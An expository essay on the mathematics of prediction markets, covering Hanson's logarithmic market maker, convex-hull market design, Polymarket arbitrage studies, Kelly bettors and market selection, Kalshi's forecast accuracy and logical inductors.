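The formula for p(i) divides each exponential by the sum of all of them, so the prices add up to 1. Chen and Vaughan (2010), in *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning*, explain that for this to happen, a cost function must charge exactly k dollars for k tickets on every outcome, since the buyer is certain to collect k dollars. Hanson's function does this because adding k to every q(i) multiplies every exponential by exp(k/b), which raises C by k.

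No single trade, however large, is an arbitrage against the program. A trader gains in an outcome only if she raises its probability. The probabilities always add up to 1, so if she raises one, she must lower another, and she loses money if the other outcome happens.

She can still make a profit whatever the weather by trading twice. Suppose she moves the price of rain to 70 cents, and a second trader then pays 109.86 dollars for 134.99 tickets, moving it to 90. She can now sell her tickets back for 72.21 dollars, a profit of 21.13. The second trader has paid for all of that profit, since the same tickets would have cost him only 88.73 dollars if he had come first. The program is no worse off than if she had never traded.

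### Separate markets on related events

A single market can also keep the prices of related events consistent. Suppose a market covers the four combinations of rain or no rain on Monday and Tuesday, each priced at 0.25. A trader bets on rain on Tuesday given rain on Monday, raising that conditional probability from 0.5 to 0.7. The price of rain on both days rises to 0.35, the price of rain on Monday only falls to 0.15, and the other two prices stay at 0.25. She wins or loses money only if it rains on Monday. The price of rain on Monday is still 0.5, but the price of rain on Tuesday has risen to 0.6, although nobody bet on Tuesday alone. Hanson proves that when there are at least three outcomes, only the logarithmic rule guarantees that a conditional bet leaves the probability of its condition unchanged.

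If the sponsor had opened a separate market for Tuesday, its price would still be 0.5. Racetracks have the same problem when they take separate bets on which horse will win and which horses will finish near the front. Suppose one market maker sells tickets on a horse winning and another sells tickets on it finishing in the top two. Both start at 50 cents with b at 100. A trader then pushes the price of a win to 60 cents. Each market's prices still add up to 1 dollar, but a win now costs more than a top-two finish, which is impossible if both prices are probabilities. A bettor can sell 20.27 tickets on a win for 11.66 dollars and buy 20.27 on a top-two finish for 10.65 dollars. She keeps at least 1.02 dollars (calculated from the unrounded amounts), and both prices end up at about 55 cents.

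One market for the whole race would prevent this, but ten horses can finish in more than 3.6 million orders. Computing logarithmic prices for bets such as "horse A beats horse B" is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of counting problems with no known fast solution. *Efficient Market Making via Convex Optimization, and a Connection to Online Learning* (Abernethy, Chen and Vaughan, 2012) describes how Yahoo's Predictalot, a play-money market on a basketball tournament with 2^63 possible results, instead estimated its prices from random samples. But sampling can give two different quotes for the same bet when nothing has changed, and traders can profit from the difference.

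### Prices inside the convex hull

*An Optimization-Based Framework for Automated Market-Making* (Abernethy, Chen and Vaughan, 2010) first set out a different approach, which starts from the claims the sponsor wants to sell and builds a market maker to fit them. It lists what every claim pays in each state. In the horse example, the claims on a win and on a top-two finish pay (1, 1) if the horse wins, (0, 1) if it comes second and (0, 0) otherwise.

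Plotted in the plane, these three payoff vectors are the corners of a triangle. The triangle is their convex hull, the set of all their weighted averages. If the weights are probabilities, a weighted average of the payoffs is a list of expected payoffs, so the points in the triangle are exactly the prices that fit some probability distribution. This is the condition in de Finetti's theorem. The prices (0.6, 0.5) allow a Dutch book because they are outside the triangle.

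Abernethy and colleagues ask five things of a market maker:

- The cost of a purchase doesn't depend on how the trader splits it up.
- Very small purchases have a definite price.
- Buying something never lowers its price.
- No trade makes a profit in every state.
- Traders can move the prices to match any belief.

They prove that such a market maker must use a convex cost function, one that curves upwards, and that the prices traders can reach must be exactly those in the convex hull. The ban on sure profits keeps prices inside the hull, and the last condition lets traders reach every price in it.

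The designer chooses a function R(x) that curves upwards over the hull. Given q, the tickets sold so far, the program finds the point x in the hull where x·q − R(x) is largest. That point gives the prices, and the value of x·q − R(x) there is C(q). Hanson's rule is the case where R(x) is b times the sum of x(i) ln x(i). The sponsor can lose at most the difference between R's highest value at a payoff vector and its lowest value in the hull. For Hanson's rule, this is again b ln n.

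The method works even with infinitely many states. Abernethy and colleagues forecast where a falling satellite will land by offering three claims, one for each coordinate of the landing point. The convex hull is then a solid ball, and a short formula gives the prices.

For some sets of claims, such as bets on which of two horses will finish ahead, the hull is too complicated to compute with, so the designer can use a simpler region that contains it. Prices may then fall outside the hull and allow Dutch books, but Abernethy and colleagues prove that the limit on the sponsor's loss stays the same, because other traders pay for the arbitrage.

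In the two horse markets, the trader who pushed the price of a win to 60 cents paid 22.31 dollars for 40.55 tickets. She could instead have bought 20.27 tickets in each market for a total of 21.30 dollars, and collected the same amount if the horse won, 20.27 dollars more if it came second, and nothing otherwise, as before. She overpaid by 1.02 dollars, which is the amount the bettor later collected. So a market maker that loses money to a bettor because its prices are incoherent may be no poorer overall, if it has already taken that money from whoever made them incoherent.

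A region that is too small is much more dangerous. If a program capped the price of a rain ticket at 90 cents, traders who could see that it was already raining would buy tickets without limit, and the sponsor would lose 10 cents on each.

### Market makers as learning algorithms

Chen and Vaughan show that these market makers are mathematically the same as a family of learning algorithms. In the learning problem, a program takes advice from N experts over many rounds. It gives the experts weights that add up to 1. After each round, every expert has a loss between 0 and 1, and the program's loss is the weighted average of these losses. Its regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single expert. An algorithm is called no-regret if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero, even if an adversary chooses the losses.

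Chen and Vaughan turn a market maker into such an algorithm by simulating a market with one outcome for each expert. When an expert suffers a loss, imaginary traders sell tickets on that expert in proportion to the loss.

| In the market | In the learning problem |
| --- | --- |
| Outcome | Expert |
| Traders sell εℓ tickets on an outcome | The expert suffers a loss of ℓ |
| Price of the outcome | Weight on the expert |
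| Limit on the sponsor's loss | Source of the limit on regret |
| The function R | The regularizer, a term that stops the weights changing too abruptly |

Under Hanson's rule, an expert with total loss L gets a weight proportional to exp(−ηL), where η is ε/b. This is the Weighted Majority algorithm. If η is 0.5 and two experts have total losses of 3 and 5, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27.

The limit on regret comes from the limit on the sponsor's loss. The imaginary traders have only sold tickets, so the market maker has paid them money, roughly ε times the algorithm's total loss, and holds tickets in return. It loses most if the winning outcome is the one whose tickets it holds fewest of, which belongs to the best expert. In that case it gets back ε times the best expert's total loss, so its net loss is roughly ε times the regret. This can exceed the sponsor's limit only by a small error,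 which arises because prices move during each trade. With the best choice of ε, the regret under Hanson's rule after T rounds is at most 2√(T ln N). For 10 experts and 10,000 rounds, that is about 303, or 0.03 per round.

Chen and Vaughan suggest that this connection may help explain why prediction markets make good forecasts, since the market maker treats each trade as training data. The regret limit gives little support for this because it holds for any sequence of trades, including trades by people who know nothing about the event. Accuracy therefore has to come from the traders, and whose beliefs the price reflects depends partly on how much money each of them has. The algorithm also has no opinion about which expert is right, and its weights are coherent because a formula makes them add up to 1.

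### Arbitrage on Polymarket

Polymarket, a large prediction market, stopped using automated market makers in late 2022. Its traders now post their own offers to buy and sell, so prices stay consistent only if somebody profits from correcting them.

*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much traders made this way in markets that closed between April 2024 and April 2025. The researchers went through 86 million bids, grouped the bids each account made within about an hour, and checked whether the resulting tickets were sure to pay more than they had cost. If a trader had skipped an unlikely outcome, the researchers added an estimate of its price.

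| Trade | Estimated profit (millions of dollars) |
| --- | --- |
| Buying YES and NO on one question for less than 1 dollar | 5.9 |
| Selling YES and NO on one question for more than 1 dollar | 4.7 |
| Buying YES on all outcomes of an event | 11.1 |
| Selling YES on all outcomes of an event | 0.6 |
| Buying NO on all outcomes of an event | 17.3 |
| Trading between separate markets | 0.1 |

The total profit was almost 40 million dollars, and the most successful account made about 2 million of it. Saguillo and colleagues also looked for separate markets that could contradict each other. They had a language model compare 46,360 pairs of political markets that closed on the day of the 2024 US election, and after further checks, 13 pairs had the strict logical link they were looking for. In one pair, one market was on who would win the popular vote and the other was on whether that person would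 become president. Such markets did contradict each other, but mostly when few people were trading, and the available profit was usually small. The search left out weaker links, such as the one between a team winning its semifinal and winning the final.

The 40 million probably includes a lot of profit that wasn't riskless. Suppose a trader buys YES at 40 cents, and some news 50 minutes later lets her buy NO at 50 cents. Saguillo and colleagues would count her 10-cent profit as arbitrage, but she would have lost money if the news had gone the other way.

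In *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026) applied a stricter test. They counted a profit only if the trader bought a complete set of tickets within ten minutes, or bought tickets and exchanged them through Polymarket's converter within about ten seconds. They left out trades in YES and NO on a single question, because Polymarket shows these as two views of the same list of offers. In a week of data from May 2026, the two views matched except for 20 isolated glitches, though that doesn't prove they always matched in 2024. For the period that Saguillo and colleagues studied, profits under the stricter test total $291,424, about 1% of the $29 million Saguillo and colleagues reported for events with several outcomes. The test misses traders who worked more slowly or skipped a hopeless outcome, so the true figure may be higher, but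 the test is much closer to what "arbitrage" means in the theorem.

Over all the periods they studied, Gebele and colleagues found about 1.12 million dollars of arbitrage profit, 97 percent of it through the converter. Suppose an event has three possible outcomes, A, B and C. NO tickets on A and B together pay 1 dollar if A or B happens, and 2 dollars if C does. This is the same payout as 1 dollar plus a YES ticket on C, and the converter will make this exchange immediately, but not the reverse. A trader can therefore get much of her money back within seconds if NO tickets are too cheap, but if YES tickets are too cheap, she has to buy one on every outcome and wait for the event to settle.

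In hours sampled from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found 2,098 episodes in which YES tickets were too cheap and only 36 in which NO tickets were. Some of the YES episodes may not be arbitrage once we allow for interest. If a full set of YES tickets costs 98 cents and pays a dollar in a year, it returns about 2 percent, and a trader who could earn 4 percent on a riskless loan has no reason to buy it. The typical profit per conversion fell from about 1 dollar in the first half of 2024 to 8 cents by early 2026, apparently because of competition.

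### Paying for evidence

No one can tell from a market price why traders hold the opinions behind it. In *Evidence Markets*, Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026) propose a version of Hanson's rule that also pays traders for evidence. In this version, b falls as the quality of the evidence in the market rises. A trader's payment is the new b times the logarithm of her probability for the outcome that happens, minus the old b times the logarithm of the previous probability for that outcome.

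Suppose a market with two outcomes stands at 0.5 each, and a trader submits evidence that lowers b from 100 to 90. Even if she leaves the prices unchanged, she receives 10 ln 2, or 6.93 dollars, whichever outcome happens. This riskless profit is a deliberate payment for her information. The payment is largest on average when the market is most uncertain, and the sponsor's total loss is still at most the original b times ln n. But a trader could collect the same reward for worthless evidence that looked good. Hossain and colleagues therefore suggest using a language model to check submissions and letting traders stake money to dispute its decisions.

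They also want to run markets on questions that no future event will settle, such as which of two language models is better at a task. Traders would submit test questions with answers as evidence. After a fixed number of submissions, the market scores each model by the share it gets right and draws the winner at random, with odds that favour the higher score. A temperature setting controls how strongly the odds favour it. At a high temperature, any one trader's questions barely change the odds, so traders have less reason to hold back questions that hurt the model they have bet on.

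But it also makes the result more random. With a temperature of 1, a model that answers 70 percent of the questions correctly has only a 55 percent chance of beating one that answers 50 percent. Traders who knew both scores would still price the better model at only 55 cents. Hossain and colleagues answer that the sponsor can ignore the price and compare the scores directly.

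## A market of Kelly bettors: how profits and losses reweight beliefs

An automated market maker's formula keeps its prices coherent, but only its traders can make them accurate, and richer traders can move prices further. If every trader sizes her bets by the Kelly criterion, the price is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. When a bet settles, the traders' shares of the wealth change just as Bayes' rule would change the probabilities of competing hypotheses.

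### How much to bet

Suppose a ticket that pays 1 dollar if an event happens costs 50 cents, and a bettor gives the event a probability of 0.6. She expects to make 20 cents on every dollar she bets, so betting everything she owns would maximise her expected profit. If she did this on ten such events in a row, she would have a 99.4 percent chance of losing it all.

In 1956, John Kelly proposed that a bettor should instead maximise the expected logarithm of her wealth. Each bet multiplies her wealth by some number, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. Over many similar bets, the average logarithm of these multipliers therefore determines how fast her wealth grows.

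| Share of wealth she bets | Expected profit per bet | Long-run growth per bet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 4% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 10% | −3.3% |
| 100% | 20% | Ruin |

If she bets half her money each time, her expected profit is high because of rare runs of good luck, but she will almost certainly lose nearly all her money.

In general, suppose the price is c and her belief p is higher. If she spends a fraction f of her wealth on tickets, her wealth is multiplied by 1 − f + f/c if the event happens and by 1 − f if it doesn't. The expected logarithm is

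p ln(1 − f + f/c) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f),

and it is largest when f = (p − c)/(1 − c). With that f, the two multipliers become p/c and (1 − p)/(1 − c). They are the same for a bettor whose belief is below the price and who bets against the event.

She can get the same result more simply by dividing all her money between tickets for the event and tickets against it, in the proportions p and 1 − p, without looking at the price.

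### The price and the payouts

Emma and Felix are Kelly bettors with 100 dollars each. Emma gives an event a probability of 0.8, and Felix gives it 0.4.

To find the price at which their trades balance, let W be the total wealth of all the bettors. A dollar can back one ticket for the event and one against it, so there are W tickets of each kind. Bettor i has w(i) dollars and spends p(i)w(i) on tickets for the event, which buys p(i)w(i)/c of them. These purchases have to add up to W, so

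c = [p(1)w(1) + … + p(n)w(n)] / W.

This is the wealth-weighted average of the beliefs. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) derive it in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* by balancing the money at risk against the money paid out. For Emma and Felix, the price is (80 + 40)/200, or 60 cents.

| | Emma | Felix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spends on tickets for the event, at 0.60 | 80 | 40 |
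| Spends on tickets against it, at 0.40 | 20 | 60 |
| Wealth if the event happens | 133.33 | 66.67 |
| Wealth if it doesn't | 50 | 150 |

If the event happens, Emma owns 2/3 of the money and Felix 1/3. An onlooker who starts out thinking that Emma and Felix are equally likely to have the right probability gets the same numbers from Bayes' rule. He multiplies his 0.5 for each bettor by the probability that bettor gave the event, which gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for Emma and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 for Felix. Dividing both by their total, 0.6, gives 2/3 and 1/3. The total is the market price, c. Wealth shares follow Bayes' rule in this way for any number of bettors, because each bettor's share is multiplied by p(i)/c.

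If Emma and Felix bet again on a similar event with the same beliefs, the price will be 67 cents if the first event happened and 50 cents if it didn't. Weighted by the probabilities implied by the first price, these average 0.6 × 0.667 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6, which equals the first price, so the price is a martingale under its own probabilities.

Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 Kelly bettors with equal wealth and randomly chosen beliefs, who bet 150 times on an event with a true probability of 0.5. The price closely followed the share of rounds in which the event had happened so far. After the event had happened in 10 of the first 15 rounds, the richest bettors were those with beliefs near 2/3, and the distribution of wealth across beliefs matched what Bayes' rule gives for someone who began with no idea of the probability. None of the bettors changed her beliefs, but an observer who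 saw only the prices would think a single careful learner had set them. That learner's initial opinion would correspond to how the money was divided among the bettors at the start.

### A limit on the market's errors

A forecaster's log loss on an event is ln(1/r), where r is the probability she gave to what happened. The loss is zero when r is 1 and grows without limit as r approaches zero. Let L be the total log loss of the market price over any number of rounds, and L(i) the total for bettor i over the same rounds.

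Each round multiplies a bettor's share of the wealth by the probability she gave to the outcome, divided by the probability the price gave it. Multiplying these ratios over all the rounds gives exp(L − L(i)). If she started with a share s(i), she therefore ends with s(i) × exp(L − L(i)). No share can exceed 1, so

L ≤ L(i) + ln(1/s(i)).

Emma and Felix each start with half the money, so the market's total log loss is never more than ln 2, or 0.693, above the lower of their two losses. For example, if the event happens ten times in a row, Emma's loss is 2.231 and the market's is 2.924, a gap of 0.692.

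The proof makes no assumption about how the outcomes arise, so the limit holds even if an adversary chooses them. The limit also doesn't grow with the number of rounds, unlike the regret limit for Hanson's rule. With 1,000 equally rich bettors, the market's total log loss over any period is at most 6.9 more than the best bettor's. But the limit only compares the market with the bettors in it. If they all always give an event a probability of 0.8, the price will stay at 80 cents, however rarely the event happens.

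### Cautious bettors

Many professional gamblers bet only part of what Kelly's formula recommends. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that someone who bets a fraction λ of that amount acts like a full Kelly bettor with the belief λp + (1 − λ)c, a weighted average of her own belief p and the price c. Her influence on the price is proportional to λ times her wealth. If Felix bet only half the Kelly amount, the price would rise from 60 to 67 cents, even though his belief and wealth hadn't changed.

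In a second simulation, everyone bet a fifth of the Kelly amount. A bettor then keeps at least 80 percent of her money in any round, so inaccurate bettors lose influence slowly. The price never settled. It followed an average of past outcomes in which each round counted 4 percent less than the one after it.

A bettor may also have reason not to bet at all. Felix's willingness to sell at 60 cents is evidence that he knows something Emma doesn't, and both bettors ignore this kind of evidence when they treat their beliefs as fixed. Beygelzimer and colleagues note that, in theory, a rational bettor facing rational opponents should accept the market price and set λ to zero.

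### Is a price the average belief?

In 2004, the economist Charles Manski asked why anyone should read a prediction market price as a probability. In the final version of his paper, *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2005), he considers traders who care only about expected profit and have a fixed budget, so each spends all of it on one side. At a price of 33 cents, a dollar buys three tickets for the event but only one and a half against it, so the tickets balance only if twice as much money is bet against the event as for it. We can therefore infer from the price that a third of the money belongs to people who think the event is more likely than 33 percent, but we can infer little about how much more likely they think it is.

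Manski proves that if budgets are unrelated to beliefs, a price of c is consistent with any average belief between c² and 2c − c². For a price of 33 cents, this range is roughly 0.11 to 0.56. The average is near the bottom of the range if two thirds of the traders are sure the event won't happen and the rest think its probability is just above 0.33. It is near the top if two thirds think the probability is just below 0.33 and the rest are sure the event will happen.

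In *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (2006), Wolfers and Zitzewitz reply that real traders dislike risk. If traders have logarithmic utility, which makes them Kelly bettors, the price exactly equals the wealth-weighted average of their beliefs. Steven Gjerstad reached the same result independently. For other attitudes to risk, Wolfers and Zitzewitz find the price is usually within about a percentage point of that average, provided the traders' beliefs span no more than about 10 points. Traders who are more cautious than Kelly bettors push prices towards $0 or $1, and less cautious traders push them towards 50 cents.

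Emma and Felix disagree by 40 points, but even they would trade at about 61 cents if both had a risk aversion of 3, on a scale where logarithmic utility is 1. If they cared only about expected profit, they would trade at 50 cents, and one of them would lose everything in the first round. The price would equal the other's belief from then on.

Just before the 2004 US presidential election, a ticket on George W. Bush cost 55 cents, and polls found that about 62 percent of people thought he was more likely to win than John Kerry. Wolfers and Zitzewitz calculated what average belief would fit both numbers under a range of assumptions about risk and how beliefs were spread, and all their answers were between 0.54 and 0.59. They acknowledge that this isn't a severe test, because attitudes to risk matter least when prices are near 50 cents.

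They also compared about 1.4 million forecasts from an American football contest with market prices for the same games. Prices were close to the average forecast but somewhat more extreme, as they would be if traders had a risk aversion of about 5.

After seeing these replies, Manski concluded that a price depends jointly on the traders' beliefs, budgets and attitudes to risk. Wolfers and Zitzewitz have the better case for ordinary prediction markets, where most people have little else at stake in the event. But they assume that nobody trades to hedge. The trader who paid 67 cents for a ticket on rain also had logarithmic utility, yet she thought rain only 50% likely, so the price she paid overstated her probability by 17 percentage points.

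### Which traders survive

Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, distinguish three reasons a market can forecast well: it can balance the errors of different traders, it can shift wealth to the more accurate ones, and traders can learn from each other through prices. The first two can conflict. Suppose the true probability of the event is 0.6. Emma and Felix's first price is exactly right because their errors cancel out. But if they keep betting on such events, Felix will end up with nearly all the money and the price will approach 40 cents.

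Felix wins because his expected log loss is lower. The usual measure of a belief's inaccuracy is relative entropy, the amount by which its expected log loss exceeds that of the true probability. It is 0.081 per round for Felix and 0.105 for Emma. The difference is so small that luck will outweigh it for thousands of rounds. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* argues more generally that a market that selects its most accurate trader loses any accuracy it had gained from traders' opposite biases.

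Most investors aren't Kelly bettors, and they also decide how much to save. The economist Alvaro Sandroni studied what happens to such people in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000), and Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the results. Traders with less accurate beliefs eventually lose their influence on prices under these conditions:

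- The market is complete.
- The total amount of goods stays between fixed limits.
- Everyone is equally patient, meaning that they discount the future at the same rate.
- Traders are risk-averse, and the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as a trader's consumption falls to zero.

If at least one trader has correct beliefs and total income is the same in every state, prices then approach the true probabilities.

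Beyond these conditions, attitudes to risk don't matter. In a complete market, people can trade claims on entire histories of the world. Each trader sells goods in the histories she considers unlikely and buys goods in those she considers likely. Over time, the probability that an accurate trader gave the actual history grows without limit relative to the probability that an inaccurate trader gave it. When all trades are done, the inaccurate trader's marginal utility must grow in the same proportion relative to the accurate trader's. The accurate trader's marginal utility can't fall to zero, because there is a limit to how much anyone can consume. So the inaccurate trader's marginal utility must rise without limit, which means her consumption falls to zero.

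Patience can compensate for inaccuracy. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, a survey by Blume and Easley (2008), defines a trader's survival index as the logarithm of her discount factor minus the relative entropy of her beliefs. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes. With logarithmic utility, the discount factor is the fraction of her wealth that a trader reinvests. If Felix reinvests 98 percent in each period, his index is −0.101. A trader who knows the true probability but reinvests only 90 percent has an index of −0.105, so she vanishes and the price ends up at 40 cents.

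If two traders tie for the highest index, the price may never settle. For example, when the true probability is 0.5 and two equally patient Kelly bettors believe it is 0.3 and 0.7, each will own nearly all the wealth at some times and almost none at others.

Limits on total goods also matter, because in an economy that grows forever, marginal utility can fall towards zero, and the shape of each trader's utility function affects who survives. *Market selection in large economies* (2019) finds a similar exception in markets with very many tiny traders, where one trader can become enormously richer even if total goods stay fixed.

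### When accurate traders can't bet

In an incomplete market, an accurate trader may have no way to profit from other people's mistakes. Blume and Easley give an example with a single asset. One trader knows that it doubles her money each period, while another wrongly believes that it triples his. They have the same preferences, which lead them to save more when they expect a higher return. The accurate trader saves a quarter of her wealth each period, and the optimist saves three eighths of his.

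The accurate trader and the optimist earn the same actual return on what they save, but she saves less, so in each period her wealth halves while his shrinks by only a quarter. If they start with equal wealth, she has 40 percent of their combined wealth after one period and less than 2 percent after ten. She saves less because she prefers to consume more now, which isn't a mistake. If she could sell the optimist a ticket that pays out if the asset triples in value, she would profit at his expense every time it didn't. Blume and Easley's 2006 paper has a version of the example in which adding such tickets completes the market and drives out the optimist.

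### Coherent and ruined

Emma is coherent, like every bettor in these examples, but this guarantees only that she has some chance of not losing in each round. She can still lose nearly everything to Felix over thousands of rounds.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* mentions a more extreme case, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent. He is perfectly coherent, but as a Kelly bettor he would put all his money on that outcome and lose it all on the first ordinary day. A semi-Dutch book, a bet that can lose but never win, looks more serious here than in the philosophical debate about strict coherence, because a Kelly bettor who gives zero probability to something that then happens loses everything at once and can never recover.

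Whether a bettor survives depends on how accurate its beliefs are relative to its competitors'. Emma's same belief of 0.8 would win her the money if her rival gave the event a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.4. An agent can also survive by not betting. Blume and Easley describe work by Scott Condie on traders who use maxmin expected utility, with a set of probabilities that includes the true one. If total income is the same in every state, such traders can keep their wealth by avoiding risk, but they have no effect on the price. If total income varies and the true probability is well inside their set, they vanish when competing with an accurate trader who has a single probability.

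### How well market prices forecast

Kalshi, a regulated US prediction market, opened in 2021 and sells tickets on inflation, unemployment and interest rates. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026), a Federal Reserve Board study, compares its forecasts of inflation and unemployment with Bloomberg's survey of forecasters, and its forecasts of the Federal Reserve's interest rate with the price of futures contracts. The table gives average errors in percentage points on the day of each announcement since 2022.

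| | Benchmark | Kalshi mean | Kalshi median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Headline inflation | 0.081 | 0.069 | 0.063 |
| Core inflation | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.080 |
| Unemployment | 0.109 | 0.117 | 0.107 |
| Federal Reserve rate | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.000 |

Only two of these differences from the benchmark are statistically significant, those for the median forecasts of headline inflation (at the 10 percent level) and the interest rate. The perfect record on interest rates is less impressive than it looks, because the median is always one of the rates on offer. It therefore has no error whenever the favourite wins, while a futures price is an average and will usually be slightly off. Kalshi's average did no better than the futures. Diercks and colleagues also say that the difference comes from a single meeting, in September 2024, when Kalshi's traders correctly leaned towards a half-point cut.

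Diercks and colleagues also tested whether outcomes fell in each part of Kalshi's forecast distributions as often as the prices implied. The forecasts for core inflation and interest rates passed. Those for headline inflation and unemployment were borderline, because low values occurred slightly too often. They suggest that traders pay extra for tickets on high inflation and high unemployment, as the homeowner does for fire insurance. Traders who were too pessimistic would produce the same prices, so the test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

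Prices also seem to depend on who trades. In 2025, options on SOFR, an interest rate close to the Federal Reserve's, implied that the most likely outcome for the last quarter was no cut, while Kalshi's prices favoured a quarter-point cut. SOFR was about 0.06 percentage points higher than the Federal Reserve's rate, which explains part of the gap. Diercks and colleagues think that large institutions may also have been buying protection against rates staying high, whereas Kalshi has more small investors with less to hedge.

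DeFi Rate's *Federal Reserve Study Finds Kalshi Markets Rival Traditional Economic Forecast Tools* contrasts these results with an analysis from the research network CEPR, which found signs of bias in prediction market prices and recommended treating them as useful indicators, not precise forecasts. Kalshi's record on inflation is at least as good as the survey's, and its prices are available every day. That record probably owes little to the selection of accurate traders, because Kalshi's monthly inflation markets have settled only a few dozen times, and Felix would need thousands of rounds to be confident of beating Emma.

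## The logical inductor: prices for unproved mathematical statements

A ticket on next month's inflation pays out when the government publishes the figure, but a ticket on a mathematical statement can pay out only when somebody finds a proof, even though the statement is already true or false. A logical inductor is a program that prices these mathematical tickets and revises the prices as proofs arrive. Its prices may allow a Dutch book on any given day, but over the long run no reasonably fast trading program can make unlimited money from them while risking only a limited amount.

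Ordinary coherence requires much more. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of the statement that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the statement is true, a ticket on it must cost a full dollar, like the ticket on a large prime number, even if the agent has never calculated the digit. The same goes for every theorem, however long its proof. Checking coherence is NP-complete even for a finite list of yes-or-no propositions, and for arithmetic it is impossible, because no program can decide for every statement whether a proof exists.

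A bettor who knows one theorem that the agent doesn't can therefore construct a Dutch book, as Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues note in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017). Both papers open with the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a statement with a lot of evidence but no proof. If such a statement is a theorem, anyone who sells tickets on it at 90 cents before the proof appears has incoherent prices, but it would be odd to call her unreasonable. She has logical uncertainty, which more thinking could remove without any new observation.

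### Proofs, traders and exploitation

A logical inductor works alongside a deductive process, a program that outputs a growing list of proved statements. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for whole numbers) with a proof of at most n characters.

Traders hold many tickets on statements that aren't on the list yet, so we need a way to value them. Garrabrant and colleagues consider every plausible labelling, meaning every way of labelling all statements true or false that agrees with the list so far and respects the words "not", "and" and "or". Early on, a plausible labelling may mark as true both the statement that the 87,653rd digit is a 7 and the statement that it is an 8, because nothing on the list connects the two. These labellings replace the states of the earlier markets. A labelling is ruled out when it disagrees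 with the list of proofs, whereas an ordinary learner has to decide when the evidence has ruled out a state.

A trader is a program that produces a rule each day for turning past and present prices into an order to buy or sell tickets. Garrabrant and colleagues require the trader to be efficient, meaning the time it takes to write the rule for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The size of the order must also vary continuously with prices, so a tiny price change never causes a sudden jump.

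A trader exploits the inductor if the plausible value of its cash and tickets has a lower limit but no upper limit over time. Suppose the inductor always charges 50 cents for a ticket on 1 + 1 = 2, a proof appears on day 10, and a trader buys one ticket every day. Until the proof appears, the worst plausible result is a loss of $4.50. From then on, every ticket is worth a dollar, and the trader gains 50 cents each day forever. If the trader instead buys a 50-cent ticket every day on a statement that the axioms neither prove nor refute, it doesn't exploit the inductor, because its possible loss grows as fast as its possible gain.

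The logical induction criterion says that no efficient trader exploits the prices. Any program whose prices meet it is a logical inductor.

### A statement and its negation for 90 cents

Suppose the prices of a statement and its negation add up to $0.90 on infinitely many days. A trader can buy one ticket of each kind whenever this happens. Every plausible labelling makes exactly one of the two statements true, so the pair is worth a dollar even before either statement is proved. The trader gains 10 cents each time without risking a loss, and because there are infinitely many such days, its total gain has no limit.

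Its orders have to vary continuously with prices, so it can't buy a whole pair at 0.90 and nothing at 0.91. It can phase the purchase in:

| Price of both tickets together | Pairs bought | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 or more | 0 | 0 |
| 0.94 | 0.2 | 0.012 |
| 0.92 | 0.6 | 0.048 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.10 |

In a logical inductor, therefore, the two prices can add up to 0.90 or less on only finitely many days. The same argument works for any other number below 1, and a trader that sells both tickets rules out totals that stay above 1. So the total approaches 1, and the argument doesn't require the trader to know what the statement means.

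Traders can also profit from statements that are never proved. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a trader buys ten tickets on one statement at 20 cents each and ten on another at 30 cents each, for 5 dollars in all. When the list shows that at least one of the statements is true, the tickets are worth at least 10 dollars, even if the axioms can't settle which one.

A logical inductor can misprice sentences on any finite number of days and still satisfy the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one even if someone sets all its prices on day 23 to zero. A single Dutch book makes an agent incoherent in de Finetti's sense, but a logical inductor may allow one on each of its first million days.

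### How the algorithm finds its prices

Suppose first that there is only one trader and one statement, and that the trader orders 3 − 5p tickets at a price of p dollars. It buys below 60 cents, sells above 60 cents and does nothing at 60 cents, so the algorithm charges 60 cents. If the trader instead orders 2 − p tickets, it buys at every price from 0 to 1. The algorithm then charges a dollar, and the trader can't profit because a ticket pays at most a dollar. Because orders vary continuously with the price, there is always a price at which the trader can't profit.

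With many statements, an order for one ticket can depend on the prices of all the others. Garrabrant and colleagues define a rule that adjusts every price at once. It raises each price by the number of tickets the trader wants to buy, lowers it by the number the trader wants to sell, and keeps the result between 0 and 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only tickets that cost exactly a dollar and sells only tickets that cost nothing, so it can't profit. The algorithm searches through lists of fractions until it finds prices close enough to these that the trader can gain at most 1/2^n dollars on day n, which keeps its total gain below a dollar.

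Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer had used this step in 2005 in their method of defensive forecasting. Their forecaster knows a continuous betting strategy in advance and picks each probability so that the strategy can't gain, whatever happens next. If the strategy is one that would profit from badly calibrated forecasts, the forecasts will be well calibrated, and the forecaster needs no theory of what it is forecasting. In *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading*, Svozil (2026) proves a similar result about asset prices. For any program that always returns an exact trading position, one can compute a path of prices on which the program never makes a profit.

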